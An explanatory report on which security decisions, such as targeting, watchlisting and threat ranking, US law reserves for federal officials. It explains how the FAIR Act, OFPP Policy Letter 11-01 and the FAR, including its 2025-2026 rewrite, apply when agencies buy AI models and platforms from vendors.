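# Which Security Decisions Should Never Be Delegated to AI Vendors or Their Models

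## What it means to delegate a security decision

A government delegates a security decision when it hands it, in form or in effect, to someone or something other than a public official who answers for it. Governments delegated such decisions to private contractors long before they delegated any to artificial intelligence. A US legal rule reserves certain work, known as inherently governmental functions, for federal employees because it is so closely tied to the public interest. The Department of Defense (which has used Department of War as a secondary name since September 2025) and other agencies now buy AI from private companies and use it on work that is close to inherently governmental. An AI vendor is a company that supplies a government body with a model or a platform built on models.

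Much of the argument concerns decisions about targeting, watchlisting and threat prioritization. *JP 3-60* (2018), the American armed forces' joint targeting manual, defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* describes watchlisting as the process in which agency staff identify people they suspect of involvement in terrorism and nominate them for a government list. Threat prioritization, a looser term, means ranking possible dangers so that limited attention goes first to those that look most urgent.

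### From a drone's camera to a decision

Suppose a drone is circling over a road near a military base, and a pickup truck stops twice beside the same drainage pipe. There are seven steps between the camera footage and the resolution of the incident.

1. Collect: the drone films the road. Somebody has already chosen this road over others.
2. Detect: software, or an analyst at a screen, marks a shape in the video as a vehicle.
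3. Score or rank: the truck gets a number for how suspicious it looks, or a place in a list with every other vehicle in view that morning.
4. Recommend: the software or a staff officer proposes a response, a patrol, say, or a strike.
5. Decide: an officer picks one of the options or rejects them all.
6. Act: the patrol drives out, or an aircraft fires.
7. Review: someone checks afterwards what the truck was really doing, and whether an earlier step went wrong.

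Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the sequence in much the same way, into four classes of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They warned that automation changes the work left to humans and does not simply reduce it. Their scheme leaves out review and puts recommending and deciding in one class. That grouping makes sense for an engineer, but for a lawyer or an auditor most of the problems arise from the difference between the two, since a product that only recommends leaves an official in charge, at least formally.

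One office seldom handles all the steps. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, lists six stages of American targeting, from a commander's request for options, through an intelligence staff's database of thousands of possible targets, a weapons specialist and a lawyer, to the planners and the operations staff who send orders to units. Watchlisting spreads the steps even more widely. One agency nominates a person, and a local police officer may be the one who encounters them, at a traffic stop. The officer checks the driver against the list and, if there is a possible match, is told to call the FBI's Threat Screening Center, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

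An officer who decides about the truck sees only what the earlier steps have let through. If the software ranks the truck thirty-first and the officer has time for ten vehicles, the ranking rules the truck out without anyone deciding to leave it alone. Yilma Makonnen calls this "epistemic delegation" in Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), meaning that states come to rely on private systems to produce, organize and interpret the knowledge on which military decisions rest. Older debates about contractors mostly concerned action, such as who trains a partner's forces or guards a site. Makonnen's concern is perception, which can pass to a company even while uniformed officers still give every order.

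### How the decision leaves official hands

Delegation to the vendor's employees is the most obvious kind. A company analyst watches the feed and reports that the truck is hostile, or a company engineer sits with the targeting staff and explains which alerts to trust. The Intercept (2026) described contract documents that provide for engineers and policy experts from four AI companies to brief the military and join it in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game. The documents also include training seminars. These activities don't include decisions about a truck, but they bring company staff close to the officers who will make such decisions.

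A decision can also be delegated to a model without any vendor employee being involved. Suppose the software scores a truck at 0.91 out of 1 and recommends a strike, and an officer with forty more alerts waiting clicks to approve. The officer formally made the decision, but it was effectively the software's unless the officer had a real chance to reject the recommendation.

The decision can also pass to the vendor's terms, settings and updates. Whether the truck appears on the screen depends on a threshold and on a definition of what makes a vehicle suspicious. If an engineer raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 in a routine update, a truck that scores 0.75 no longer raises an alert. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, argues that the layer of the military's command software that defines "threat" or "readiness" belongs to contractors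 as intellectual property and can change without notice. In one imagined case, an adversary moves forces in a way that an experienced analyst reads as preparation for an attack. The system shows green because the vendor calibrated its warning threshold to a different adversary in a different region, and because the categories are proprietary, the analyst cannot show the commander which of the software's assumptions are wrong. Kamien adds that AI coding assistants may now rename categories or merge thresholds while tidying up code, without any sign that those labels carry military meaning. The argument rests more on professional experience and hypothetical cases than on documented incidents, and Kamien discloses running a company that sells to national security clients. Still, changing thresholds and categories is ordinary software practice, and it can alter security decisions without anyone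 intending harm.

Terms, unlike thresholds, mostly block uses. A vendor can forbid a use in the contract or build the limit into the software. Lawfare draws this distinction in its account of the 2026 dispute over such restrictions between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how much control built-in limits can give a vendor. According to OpenAI's published account, which the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman examines in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. These include classifiers, programs that monitor use and can block it, which OpenAI can update. Tillipman points out that the contract also allows all lawful purposes, and that the published text does not settle which provision takes precedence if a classifier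 blocks a lawful use.

Contract staff are comparatively easy to identify. They have names and badges, a contract describes their tasks, and an auditor can count them and ask what they did on a given day. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) contrasts AI with Blackwater, the security company that worked in Iraq. The paper argues that Blackwater's guards operated within fairly well-defined limits, whereas agencies tend to buy AI as a general supply of "intelligence", which invites them to delegate a little more each time.

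Reliance on a model's output leaves much less evidence. The officer's approval looks the same in the file whether the officer studied the video for ten minutes or two seconds, and the truck that ranked thirty-first may leave no record that anyone would think to look for. According to Small Wars Journal, users may see the battlefield better than ever, while legislatures and auditors can see that the software identified a target but not how it weighted the data or why one option looked better than another. Settings and updates are even harder to spot, because the company makes the change, often before the case arises, and it looks like maintenance. In Kamien's experience, most senior leaders assume that a platform's categories reflect published doctrine, and few have ever seen the categories.

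Software can avoid this opacity by logging every score and every change of threshold, whereas human analysts don't log their hunches. Makonnen concedes that such records may make parts of a decision easier to reconstruct than they were under the fragmented processes the software replaces. Whether an auditor can see the logs depends largely on what the government bought and on what terms.

### What the government buys

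A model is a program that has learned patterns from data and turns an input into an output, such as a label, a score or a paragraph of text. The one that draws a box around the truck is a computer-vision model. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes foundation models as models that learn from massive datasets and perform a range of general tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are foundation models. A platform is the larger software in which models run. It gathers the drone video, radar and reports, passes them through the models and puts the results on a screen where staff can act on them. An integrator is the company that makes these parts work together on the government's networks, including classified ones.

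Palantir is the chief integrator of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, and Anthropic's Claude has supplied its language-model functions, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Responsibility for an alert may be spread across these roles. A truck can fail to appear on the screen because the vision model missed it, the platform filtered it out, or the integrator never connected the right camera. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that taxpayers paid to develop Maven Smart System but that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it back to the military. It describes the armed forces as mostly renting their AI, with limited ability to control the models and data behind it.

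Governments pay for this in several ways. The oldest is a service contract, which buys people's work, such as analysts to watch video or engineers to keep a system running. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases, lets an agency negotiate detailed terms on use, data and transparency. Tillipman observes that agencies often avoid that route for fast-moving AI purchases because it is slow.

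Under a commercial software licence, the government buys what the company already sells to other customers. The vendor's standard terms, including its rules on acceptable use, are the starting point, and the government has to bargain, and often pay, for anything more. Sometimes the AI is an extra feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, in office software that an agency already licenses, and changing the terms for the AI would mean reopening the whole agreement. A much larger example is the Army's agreement with Palantir, which the U.S. Army (2025) announced as a purchase of commercial software. It merged 75 contracts into one and runs for up to ten years. The Army can spend up to $10 billion under it but has not committed to any particular amount. The term "commercial" can be applied loosely. Toh and Ayoub note that the department has also bought Maven Smart System licences as commercial software,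 although the military needs features that are rare in the commercial market, such as the handling of classified information.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not cover other transaction agreements. The two sides write their own terms, starting from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper", and can include audit rights or leave them out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that these agreements are exempt from many of the ordinary requirements on competition, publication and pricing, though the rules on procurement ethics and national security still apply. Congress first allowed them in 1989, for research projects at one defense agency. The Department of Defense committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for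 purchases on the department's software track. In 2025 the department used them for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Finally, an agency can reach a model through another company's platform. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). An agency that buys this way may deal mainly with the platform company while depending on another supplier's model. It may also depend on that supplier through several products at once. Goodwin and Salem point out that Microsoft and Amazon also built Claude into products that federal agencies use widely.

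These forms of delegation overlap. A U.S. Army contract with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and the software that runs them, replaced more than 120 separate procurement actions and covers software, hardware, computing and support services. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a contract's title whether it is for labour, a ranking of targets, or a set of definitions that the vendor can later change.

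### A private decision and a machine decision

Each step in the truck's story raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a private party may do the work at all, and the second is whether a machine may do it, even one the government owns.

If a contractor's analyst watches the video using only a media player, this raises only the question about delegating to private parties. If the Air Force's programmers write a program, run it on the Air Force's servers, and let it fire on any truck that scores above 0.9, no company is involved, but the question about delegating to machines is as serious as it could be. A commercial targeting platform raises both questions.

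The same distinction appears in the rules. The law on inherently governmental functions concerns whether a federal employee does the work. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, concerns how much people decide, regardless of who owns the code. It requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Toh and Ayoub explain that the directive does not ban weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The Congressional Research Service reads the standard as requiring broad human involvement in how, when and why forces use the weapon, but not necessarily a person confirming each shot.

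So a government can reach different answers about delegating a decision to a vendor and delegating it to a model. It might let an automatic system shoot down incoming rockets, because no human is fast enough, and still refuse to let a company's employees command the battery. It might also forbid software to infer what the truck's driver is doing but let a contractor's analyst do so under supervision, because an officer can question the analyst.

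People often raise the two questions together in public debate. Goodwin and Salem describe AI as a second wave of privatization. The first wave replaced public workers with private ones, and the second replaces both with privately developed systems. Their longer-term remedy is for the civil service to build its own AI tools, above all in national security. That would largely address the worry about private parties, but the officer with forty alerts waiting would be in the same position as before.

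## Deciding whether a function is inherently governmental

Americans debated which federal work a private party may do long before agencies could buy AI models. The resulting rule came out of efforts to make the government buy more from business, so it covers at length who does the work. It covers much less about how far a supplier's product may shape an official's decision, and nearly all of that is in a 2011 policy letter.

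### How the rule developed

In 1955 the Bureau of the Budget, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued a bulletin on when private companies and federal offices should compete for work. OMB Circular A-76 followed in 1966. Under the current version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026), an agency announces a competition and describes the work required. Companies and the agency's own staff then submit offers, and the agency compares the costs. The circular's last revision, in 2003, ended a process that had let agencies give some work to companies without comparing costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget Circular A-76*. It also required agencies to list all their activities and label each one commercial or inherently governmental.

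The circular reportedly led to few competitions, and in 1998 Congress tried to speed up the process. The bill was first called the Freedom from Government Competition Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), and became law as the *Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998*, or FAIR Act. It requires agencies to publish a list each year of the commercial work their own employees do, and companies can challenge the list. It does not require agencies to contract anything out. The act defines "inherently governmental function" mainly to establish what stays off the list, and a White House memorandum noted that the executive branch already had the definition.

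A-76 and the FAIR Act mainly identify the work that agencies may open to competition. Neither was meant to define how much of a decision a supplier may prepare for an official.

The 2011 letter came from the opposite worry, after years of controversy over contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. Congress had told OMB to produce a single definition for all agencies, and the president had warned in a March 2009 memorandum that the line between public and private work had blurred. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), the part of OMB that sets contracting policy, then issued *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The letter kept the FAIR Act's definition and added two tests for applying it, a new category of "critical" functions, and a set of management duties.

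While OFPP was drafting its policy, about 30,000 people sent it the same form letter, asking it to widen the definition and add all security functions and all intelligence activities to the list of reserved work. OFPP refused to widen the definition, saying that contractors can properly do much of this work if agencies manage them well, but it added combat and some kinds of security operation to the list.

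The letter is guidance to agencies, and under its own terms no one can use it as the basis for a lawsuit, even if they think a contractor made a reserved decision. Enforcement depends on the agency, OMB, and any pressure from Congress and auditors.

The definition matters more now than it did in 2011. In 2009 Congress barred agencies from spending money on A-76 competitions, and it has passed similar bans since. But the Congressional Research Service reports that in April 2025 the deputy secretary of defense told the department to prioritize for privatization "all functions that are not inherently governmental". Under that instruction, work outside the definition becomes a candidate for a contract.

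### The FAIR Act definition

An inherently governmental function is one "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance" by federal employees. On its own this is close to circular, since it reserves whatever work is public enough to need reserving. The elaboration that follows it in the act is more useful. The term covers functions that require discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government, including judgments about money and entitlements. Among other things, such a function involves interpreting and carrying out the laws of the United States so as to do one of the following:

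1. Bind the United States to act or not to act, whether by contract, policy, regulation, authorization or order.
2. Determine, protect or advance American interests through military or diplomatic action, court proceedings, the management of contracts, or other means.
3. Significantly affect the "life, liberty, or property of private persons".
4. Appoint, direct or control federal officers and employees.
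5. Exert ultimate control over federal property, including the collection and spending of federal money.

An order to fire on the pickup truck beside the drainage pipe comes under several of these. It is an order, it is military action, and if the driver is a civilian, it significantly affects a private person's life. The clause on life, liberty and property also covers arrests, detentions and seizures off the battlefield. The clause applies only when the effect comes from interpreting or carrying out the law, so a contractor who drives a supply truck badly may kill someone without performing an inherently governmental function.

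The definition doesn't normally cover work that is "primarily ministerial and internal in nature", such as running a cafeteria, mailroom or warehouse. It also doesn't normally cover gathering information for officials or giving them advice, opinions, recommendations or ideas. This second exclusion is older than the FAIR Act and appears in almost the same words in an appendix to an earlier A-76 handbook, in the Clinton White House archive.

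The exclusion of advice is the most important part of the definition for AI. Nearly every product that ranks threats or proposes targets gathers information and makes recommendations, and a vendor can truthfully say so. Under the definition alone, most of these products would fall outside the category of inherently governmental functions. But the definition excludes advice only "normally", and the policy letter is useful for AI mainly because of how it handles the exceptions.

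### Applying the policy letter to a price analysis

A contracting official applies the definition in four steps, checking whether a statute classifies the function as inherently governmental, whether the function is on the list of examples, whether its nature makes it inherently governmental, and whether the discretion it involves does. If the answer to any of these is yes, federal employees must do the work.

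For example, an agency wants to buy repairs for its vehicles, and a company offers to do them for $4.2 million. An analyst supplied by a different contractor compares the offer with earlier contracts and market prices and drafts a memorandum concluding that the price is fair. The agency's contracting officer, a federal employee, signs it.

The first step is to check the statutes, because Congress sometimes reserves a specific job for government employees. Its choices can look arbitrary. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has reserved the preparation of agencies' strategic plans and the running of hydroelectric plants at Army Corps of Engineers water projects. It has also classed the instructors at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center as inherently governmental. Sometimes it achieves the same result by barring agencies from spending money to contract out a job.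 Suppose no statute reserves price analysis at this agency.

The official then turns to the letter's Appendix A, an illustrative list of 24 kinds of reserved function. The entry on federal purchasing includes determining "that prices are fair and reasonable", so the contractor's analyst cannot make that determination. Drafting the memorandum appears in Appendix B, which lists work that is close to inherently governmental but not reserved. OFPP encourages agencies to split functions up because a single function often contains some tasks that only an official may do and others that anyone may do. The official therefore has to consider drafting and determining separately instead of classifying "price analysis" as a whole.

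If the lists don't settle a case, the nature-of-the-function test applies. A function is inherently governmental if it exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, however little choice it involves. The letter's examples are representing the country in an intergovernmental body, arresting someone, and sentencing a convicted person to prison. The person serving a warrant must therefore be an officer, even if they have no choice about serving it. Several people who commented on the draft found the word "sovereign" too vague to be much use, and OFPP conceded that the test's value "may be limited" but kept it. The test doesn't cover the analyst's work, because businesses compare prices every day.

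Under the discretion test, a function belongs to federal employees if the person doing it exercises discretion that commits the government to one course of action when at least two exist. There is an exception if existing policies or orders already limit the choice by setting a range of acceptable decisions and putting those decisions under meaningful oversight, with final approval by an official whenever necessary. For example, Appendix A says an agency may let a contractor buy supplies for it at prices within a range the agency has set.

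Discretion alone does not make work inherently governmental. Contractors may choose their methods, decide whom to consult and emphasize some conclusions over others. They may also develop options or carry out a course of action, as long as they have no authority to decide the overall course and an official can override them. An analyst who leaves a 2019 contract out of a price analysis because fuel was cheaper then is using permitted discretion. On paper, the analysis is not inherently governmental, because the analyst makes a recommendation and a government officer makes the decision.

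### When support becomes the decision

Even when federal officials formally make the decision, the letter bars a contractor from doing work so extensive, or so close to the finished product, "as to effectively preempt the Federal officials' decision-making process". To avoid that, the agency must state in the contract what the contractor may decide. It must also keep enough trained employees of its own, for as long as the contract runs, to judge the work independently and reject it.

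In the explanation it published with the letter, OFPP says that when a contractor drafts a price memorandum, the official's review "must be meaningful" and cannot be a "rubber stamp". OFPP considers a review a rubber stamp if the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft for itself or consider alternatives.

Suppose two contracting officers receive the same memorandum. One has bought vehicle repairs for years, notices that the 2019 contract is missing, asks about it, and has the analyst redo the comparison. The other arrived last month from an office that buys furniture, has no training in pricing, and signs without being able to follow the analyst's spreadsheet. Both have the same legal power to refuse, but under OFPP's reasoning the second officer's signature is a rubber stamp, and the contractor has in effect set the price.

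Agencies should also consider whether "time constraints, the operational environment, or other conditions" would keep them from managing the contractor or restrict their power of final approval. If so, according to the letter, "government performance may be the only way" for officials to keep control. Its example is guarding people in a volatile, high-risk place, where events are too unpredictable for anyone to define the range of acceptable conduct in advance. A milder case would be the experienced officer who has little time to review the price memorandum because it arrives an hour before the agency's funding expires.

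This part of the letter applies well to AI because it makes the exclusion for advice conditional. A recommendation counts as advice only while the official can give effective approval, which requires the time, information, skill and authority to reject it. The officer with forty alerts waiting has the authority but may lack the time, information and skill.

However, an agency makes this judgment when it plans the contract, before anyone knows how many alerts there will be. Under the letter, agencies are to keep reviewing how their contractors work in practice. If a contractor has begun doing reserved work, the agency must strengthen its oversight, and if that fails, it must bring the work in-house, for example by letting a contract option lapse. But an agency that bought a ranking tool expecting twenty alerts a day would have to notice that the number had risen to two thousand.

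### Closely associated and critical functions

The analyst's draft is closely associated work, meaning a contractor may do it under extra oversight because it is close to an inherently governmental function. OFPP's table of examples pairs such tasks with the reserved ones they support. Contractors may draft policy documents and screen résumés "in accordance with agency guidelines", but only officials may determine the policy or interview and select people for federal jobs.

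Résumé screening is the letter's closest example to software that scores people or threats. OFPP allowed contractors to pick out the top résumés for an official to review, as long as the agency wrote the screening guidelines. An official can check a human screener's work by comparing a few rejected résumés with those guidelines. It is much less clear whether a model's learned weights count as following them.

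Before an agency contracts out closely associated work, it must give special consideration to using federal employees. The Department of Defense has a further duty to keep its reliance on contractors for such work as low as practicable. If a contractor gets the job anyway, the checklist in Appendix C applies:

- The contract sets a range of acceptable decisions, and the agency establishes in advance how officials will oversee and approve what the contractor does.
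- The agency assigns enough qualified employees to watch the work and keep it from growing into something reserved.
- Oversight does not become so close that the contractor's staff turn into government employees in all but name, which federal rules call unauthorized personal services.
- The agency labels contractors and their work products wherever Congress or the public might mistake them for the government's own.
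- The agency looks for conflicts of interest and avoids or reduces them.

For the price memorandum, this means telling the analyst which methods are acceptable, naming an employee who understands pricing to review the draft, and confirming that the analyst's firm does no business with the repair company. The personal-services point can be more restrictive than it seems, because the letter says not to contract the work out at all if the only way to keep control is to direct the contractor's people hour by hour.

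The category of critical functions addresses a different risk, that an agency might lose the ability to do its own job. A function is critical if the agency needs it to perform and keep control of its mission. OFPP declined to write a list because what is critical to one agency may be marginal to another, but it gave examples, such as mediation at the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service. Contractors may do critical work, even a lot of it, provided the agency keeps enough skilled people to understand what it needs, come up with alternatives and manage the contractor. The agency must also be able to continue the work if the contractor defaults, using its own staff, another contractor or both.

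A function can be both closely associated and critical. Price analysis is probably both at an agency that mostly buys things, and the agency would be in trouble if every employee who could do it had retired. An intelligence office that could not rank threats when its vendor's platform went down would fail the same requirement, even if an official had carefully approved every earlier ranking.

### What the lists reserve in security work

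The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has its own list of reserved functions, which predates the letter. OFPP said in 2011 that it would work with the regulation's drafters to align the two. The current list in *FAR Overhaul*, part of a wider rewrite of the regulation, still differs from the letter's.

| Function | Policy letter's list | FAR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding military forces | Yes | Yes |
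| Directing and controlling intelligence and counter-intelligence operations | Yes | Yes |
| Directly conducting criminal investigations | Yes | Yes |
| Holding hearings on security clearances, or on matters of personal reputation | Yes | Yes |
| Combat | Yes | No |
| Certain security operations connected with combat | Yes | No |
| Determining that prices are fair and reasonable | Yes | No |

Despite the missing entries, an agency still may not hire a company to fight, because the FAR forbids contracts for any inherently governmental function and its list of those functions is expressly not exhaustive. The missing entries matter more for borderline work. A contracting officer who consults only the regulation will find nothing on guarding a convoy through contested territory, and may never open the policy letter.

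The letter lists "combat" without defining it. Its much longer entry on security reserves operations that directly support combat as part of a larger armed force, operations that reinforce people who are already fighting, and security work in places where the responsible federal official sees significant potential for it to turn into combat. Where American troops are present, that official should ask the military commander. Contractors may still defend themselves and others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. OFPP added that other security work in hostile places is not automatically open to contractors, and that agencies should judge it case by case. Appendix B lists moving prisoners and staffing non-military security details as closely associated work, which contractors may do.

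Some entries are narrower than they first appear. Both lists include the direction and control of intelligence operations, but not the analysis of what those operations collect. Senders of the form letter had asked OFPP to reserve all intelligence activities, but it did not go that far. Neither list mentions choosing targets, putting people on a watchlist or ranking threats. Each of these may include a listed function, such as commanding forces, but an official has to apply the tests to determine whether the rest is inherently governmental.

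OFPP mistakenly addressed the letter only to the heads of civilian departments, although it mattered most to the Defense Department. In February 2012, OFPP published a correction under the same title in the Federal Register (2012) to make clear that defense agencies also had to follow the letter. The only other change corrected a reference to the FAR.

The Department of Defense also has its own rule, Instruction 1100.22, issued in 2010 and amended in 2017, for deciding which work goes to military personnel, civilian employees or contractors (Department of Defense, 2017). It merges older definitions, including those in A-76 and the FAR, into one set of criteria and sorts work into three groups: inherently governmental, commercial but exempt from private performance, and commercial and open to private performance. Defense agencies must use the instruction when they certify that a contract contains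 no inherently governmental work, and must also confirm that none of the work is in the exempt group.

That exempt group could prove useful for AI because it lets the department keep a job in government hands without having to argue that the job is inherently governmental. An official who thinks threat ranking should stay in-house, but doubts that it meets the FAIR Act's definition, could consider the exemption instead. It is uncertain how well the criteria suit newer kinds of warfare. The department once asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises it, to review whether its guidance on the mix was clear and up to date, particularly for cyber, unmanned systems and space.

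### The principal-agent test

A few of the people who commented on OFPP's draft proposed a further test based on the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an agent hired to act for a principal has its own interests and usually knows more about the work. Under this test, a function would be inherently governmental if handing it to outsiders would create serious risks because the government would find it hard to control how they did it. OFPP rejected the proposal because it thought the test would identify much the same functions as the existing tests, and it feared that agencies would become more confused about which functions were inherently governmental.

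The first reason is plausible for human contractors. A guard in a volatile city is hard to control because nobody can specify acceptable conduct in advance, but the discretion test already covers that problem.

With AI, the sovereign-power and discretion tests can pick out different functions from a principal-agent test. Suppose a vendor's model ranks threats for an intelligence office. Ranking threats is not an exercise of sovereign power. The tool also seems to pass the discretion test, because the vendor has no authority to decide anything and an official can override any rank. Yet the vendor may have changed a threshold in last week's update, and the official may have no way to find out. A principal-agent test would catch this, since it is concerned with the difficulty of controlling someone who knows more than you do.

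The clause on preemption narrows the difference, because an official could fairly treat a hidden threshold as one of the "other conditions" that keep an agency from managing its contractor. But the official would already have to suspect a problem, and the letter's own examples, a hostile environment and a shortage of time, are conditions that anyone present can see.

If anything, OFPP's worry about confusion has grown. Almost no agency can inspect how its email system or satellite receivers work internally, so a test based on difficulty of control might cover much ordinary software. The answer could also change with each new version of a model. Reserving the work for federal employees would exclude the contractor but would not make the model easier to oversee.

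There is therefore more reason to ask the principal-agent question than there was in 2011, but not much more reason to add it to the definition. Agencies could answer it in paperwork they already have to produce. Before an agency seeks offers for a service contract, the FAR requires it to determine in writing that none of the contract's functions is inherently governmental. This determination should emphasize how far the facts restrict officials' discretion and accountability. For an AI product, it could state how the agency would learn that the vendor had changed the model, and who in the agency could tell whether the change mattered.

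## Checking whether the rule covers an AI purchase

The FAR's main check on inherently governmental work, subpart 7.5, applies to "all contracts for services". The government gets most of its AI as products, so an agency can buy one that does work close to a reserved decision without having to ask whether the decision is reserved.

### One ranking, bought four ways

Suppose an intelligence office gets two thousand alerts a day and wants a ranking, so that its officers read the most serious ones first.

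The office could hire a company to supply eight analysts. Because that is a service contract, *FAR Overhaul* requires the office to determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The office must do this when it submits the statement of work and whenever it modifies that statement, so at least one person has to consider whether the officers could still disagree with the analysts.

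The office could license ranking software instead. This would have the same effect on what the officers read, but the office would be buying a product, and no one would have to write a determination. Jessica Tillipman, in Washington Technology, describes this kind of commercial purchase as the most common way the government buys AI.

Cloud subscriptions are harder to classify. The FAR has long defined a service contract as one that directly engages a contractor's "time and effort" to perform a task. A company that runs the model on its own servers and retunes it every month is arguably doing that, while a company that delivers a finished program is not. Contracting officers could reasonably disagree about cases in between, and classifying the purchase as a product means less paperwork.

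An other transaction agreement is outside the FAR, so subpart 7.5 would not apply even if the agreement supplied the eight analysts. The office might also switch on a ranking feature in a platform it already licenses, in which case there may be no new purchase or statement of work. If an integrator runs the platform under a service contract, the determination covers the integrator's tasks, and the company that made the model may not appear in it.

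A second, broader FAR provision is easy to miss. It requires agency heads to ensure that no one starts a purchase request or signs a contract that would lead to a contractor performing an inherently governmental function. They must also ensure that agencies manage all contracts well enough to keep "effective official control". These requirements are in the general rules on planning, which cover products as well as services. The older codified text, *Part 7*, contains nearly the same words. Neither requirement comes with a form, so if an agency ignores them, no document will be missing from the file.

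| How the office gets its ranking | Written determination | Agency head's general duty |
|---|---|---|
| Company analysts | Required | Applies |
| Software licence | Not required | Applies |
| Other transaction agreement | Not required | Does not apply |
| New feature in a licensed platform | Usually not required | Applies, but there may be no purchase to prompt a check |

The FAIR Act's definition describes functions, not purchases, so ranking threats has the same legal character whether an analyst or a program does it. The act doesn't ban anything based on that definition, and the substantive duty to keep work that meets it in federal hands comes from OMB's 2011 policy letter. It is doubtful whether the letter binds an other transaction agreement, because OFPP makes policy for procurement and Congress set those agreements apart from procurement contracts.

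An agency that licenses ranking software without making the determination has therefore probably not violated any FAR procedure. It may still have violated OMB policy if its officers cannot effectively reject the software's rankings.

### The FAR rewrite

The text of the rule is changing. In April 2025 an executive order told the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, to keep only the provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound purchasing. The council first posted model text online, without publishing it in the Federal Register, and agencies had 30 days to adopt it, according to the National Law Review. Virtually all of them did, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Part 7 now has a codified version and a newer version that most agencies follow. The newer version keeps subpart 7.5 and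 the written determination but removes the contents of subpart 7.3, which covered the choice between contractors and government staff.

Formal rulemaking began in June 2026. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) proposes to move the rule on inherently governmental functions from Part 7, on planning, to Part 37, on service contracts. The council presents this as a reorganization, not a change of policy. It reasons that deciding what must stay governmental is a critical part of planning "specifically for service contracts".

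The move could matter more for AI purchases than the council suggests. Someone who buys software has to read the part on planning but has no reason to open the part on services. According to Wiley, the proposal would also define a service contract as one whose primary purpose is "obtaining services". A large software licence that comes with a few company engineers would then probably count as a product, even if the engineers sit beside the officers who use the software.

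Two other changes would remove duties that could have filled the gap. The council would delete the subpart on management oversight of service contracts, which it considers generic and not required by statute. It would also replace the long list of agency heads' planning duties with a few high-level ones. The three examples it gives are streamlined procedures, criteria for high-risk contracts, and opportunities for small businesses. An official who relies on the general duty to keep contractors out of reserved work should check whether that duty is in the final text.

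Comments on these proposals were due by July 23, 2026. The council plans twelve proposed rules in all and gave no date for final rules. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers 16 more parts, including Part 12, under which agencies buy commercial software. The overhaul was still under way at the start of October, according to Federal News Network's *In 'unusual arrangement,' Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026). Until final rules take effect, most agencies are working from the 2025 text.

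### Replacing staff with software

The FAR Council emptied subpart 7.3 because of Congress's long-running ban on A-76 competitions. Current Defense Department guidance, *PGI 207.302 Policy* (2026), treats the ban as continuing and describes it as prohibiting the department from converting to contract "any work currently performed (or designated for performance) by civilian personnel".

This ban is hard to reconcile with the department's April 2025 memo, which made functions that are not inherently governmental candidates for privatization. Under the ban, an office cannot simply replace eight civilian analysts with eight contract analysts. But a March 2025 memo told the department to "realign the size" of its civilian workforce. An office could lose its analysts that way and later license a program to do the ranking.

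Whether an AI purchase counts as converting the work depends on whether a licensed program's output is contract performance. If it isn't, the purchase avoids both the written determination and the ban. This is an inference from the rules, not a documented practice, but such a practice would be hard to document because the lists that the FAIR Act requires are often old and irregular. The Congressional Research Service reports this problem and notes that the department's inspector general last issued a list for fiscal year 2017. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, has published draft legislation to reduce the "burden" of those lists and of a separate inventory of service contracts.

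### Who can enforce the rule

Enforcement starts with the office that wants the work. The agency head or a "designated requirements official" signs the written determination, and the agency settles any disagreement under its own procedures before it asks for offers. OMB officials may review and change an agency's decision about whether a function is inherently governmental, but they are unlikely to hear about it when the agency has bought a product and written no determination.

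Companies can challenge a purchase by filing a bid protest, a complaint that an agency broke the rules in awarding a contract, with the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. A protester needs a direct economic interest in the award. That rules out the driver whose truck the software ranked, the traveller whose name it put forward, and most people who would argue that the government should not have bought the work at all. A company that lost a contract for threat ranking usually wants to win it, so it has little to gain from proving that only federal employees may rank threats. GAO generally doesn't review awards of other transaction agreements, although it will hear a timely complaint that an agency should have used a procurement contract instead.

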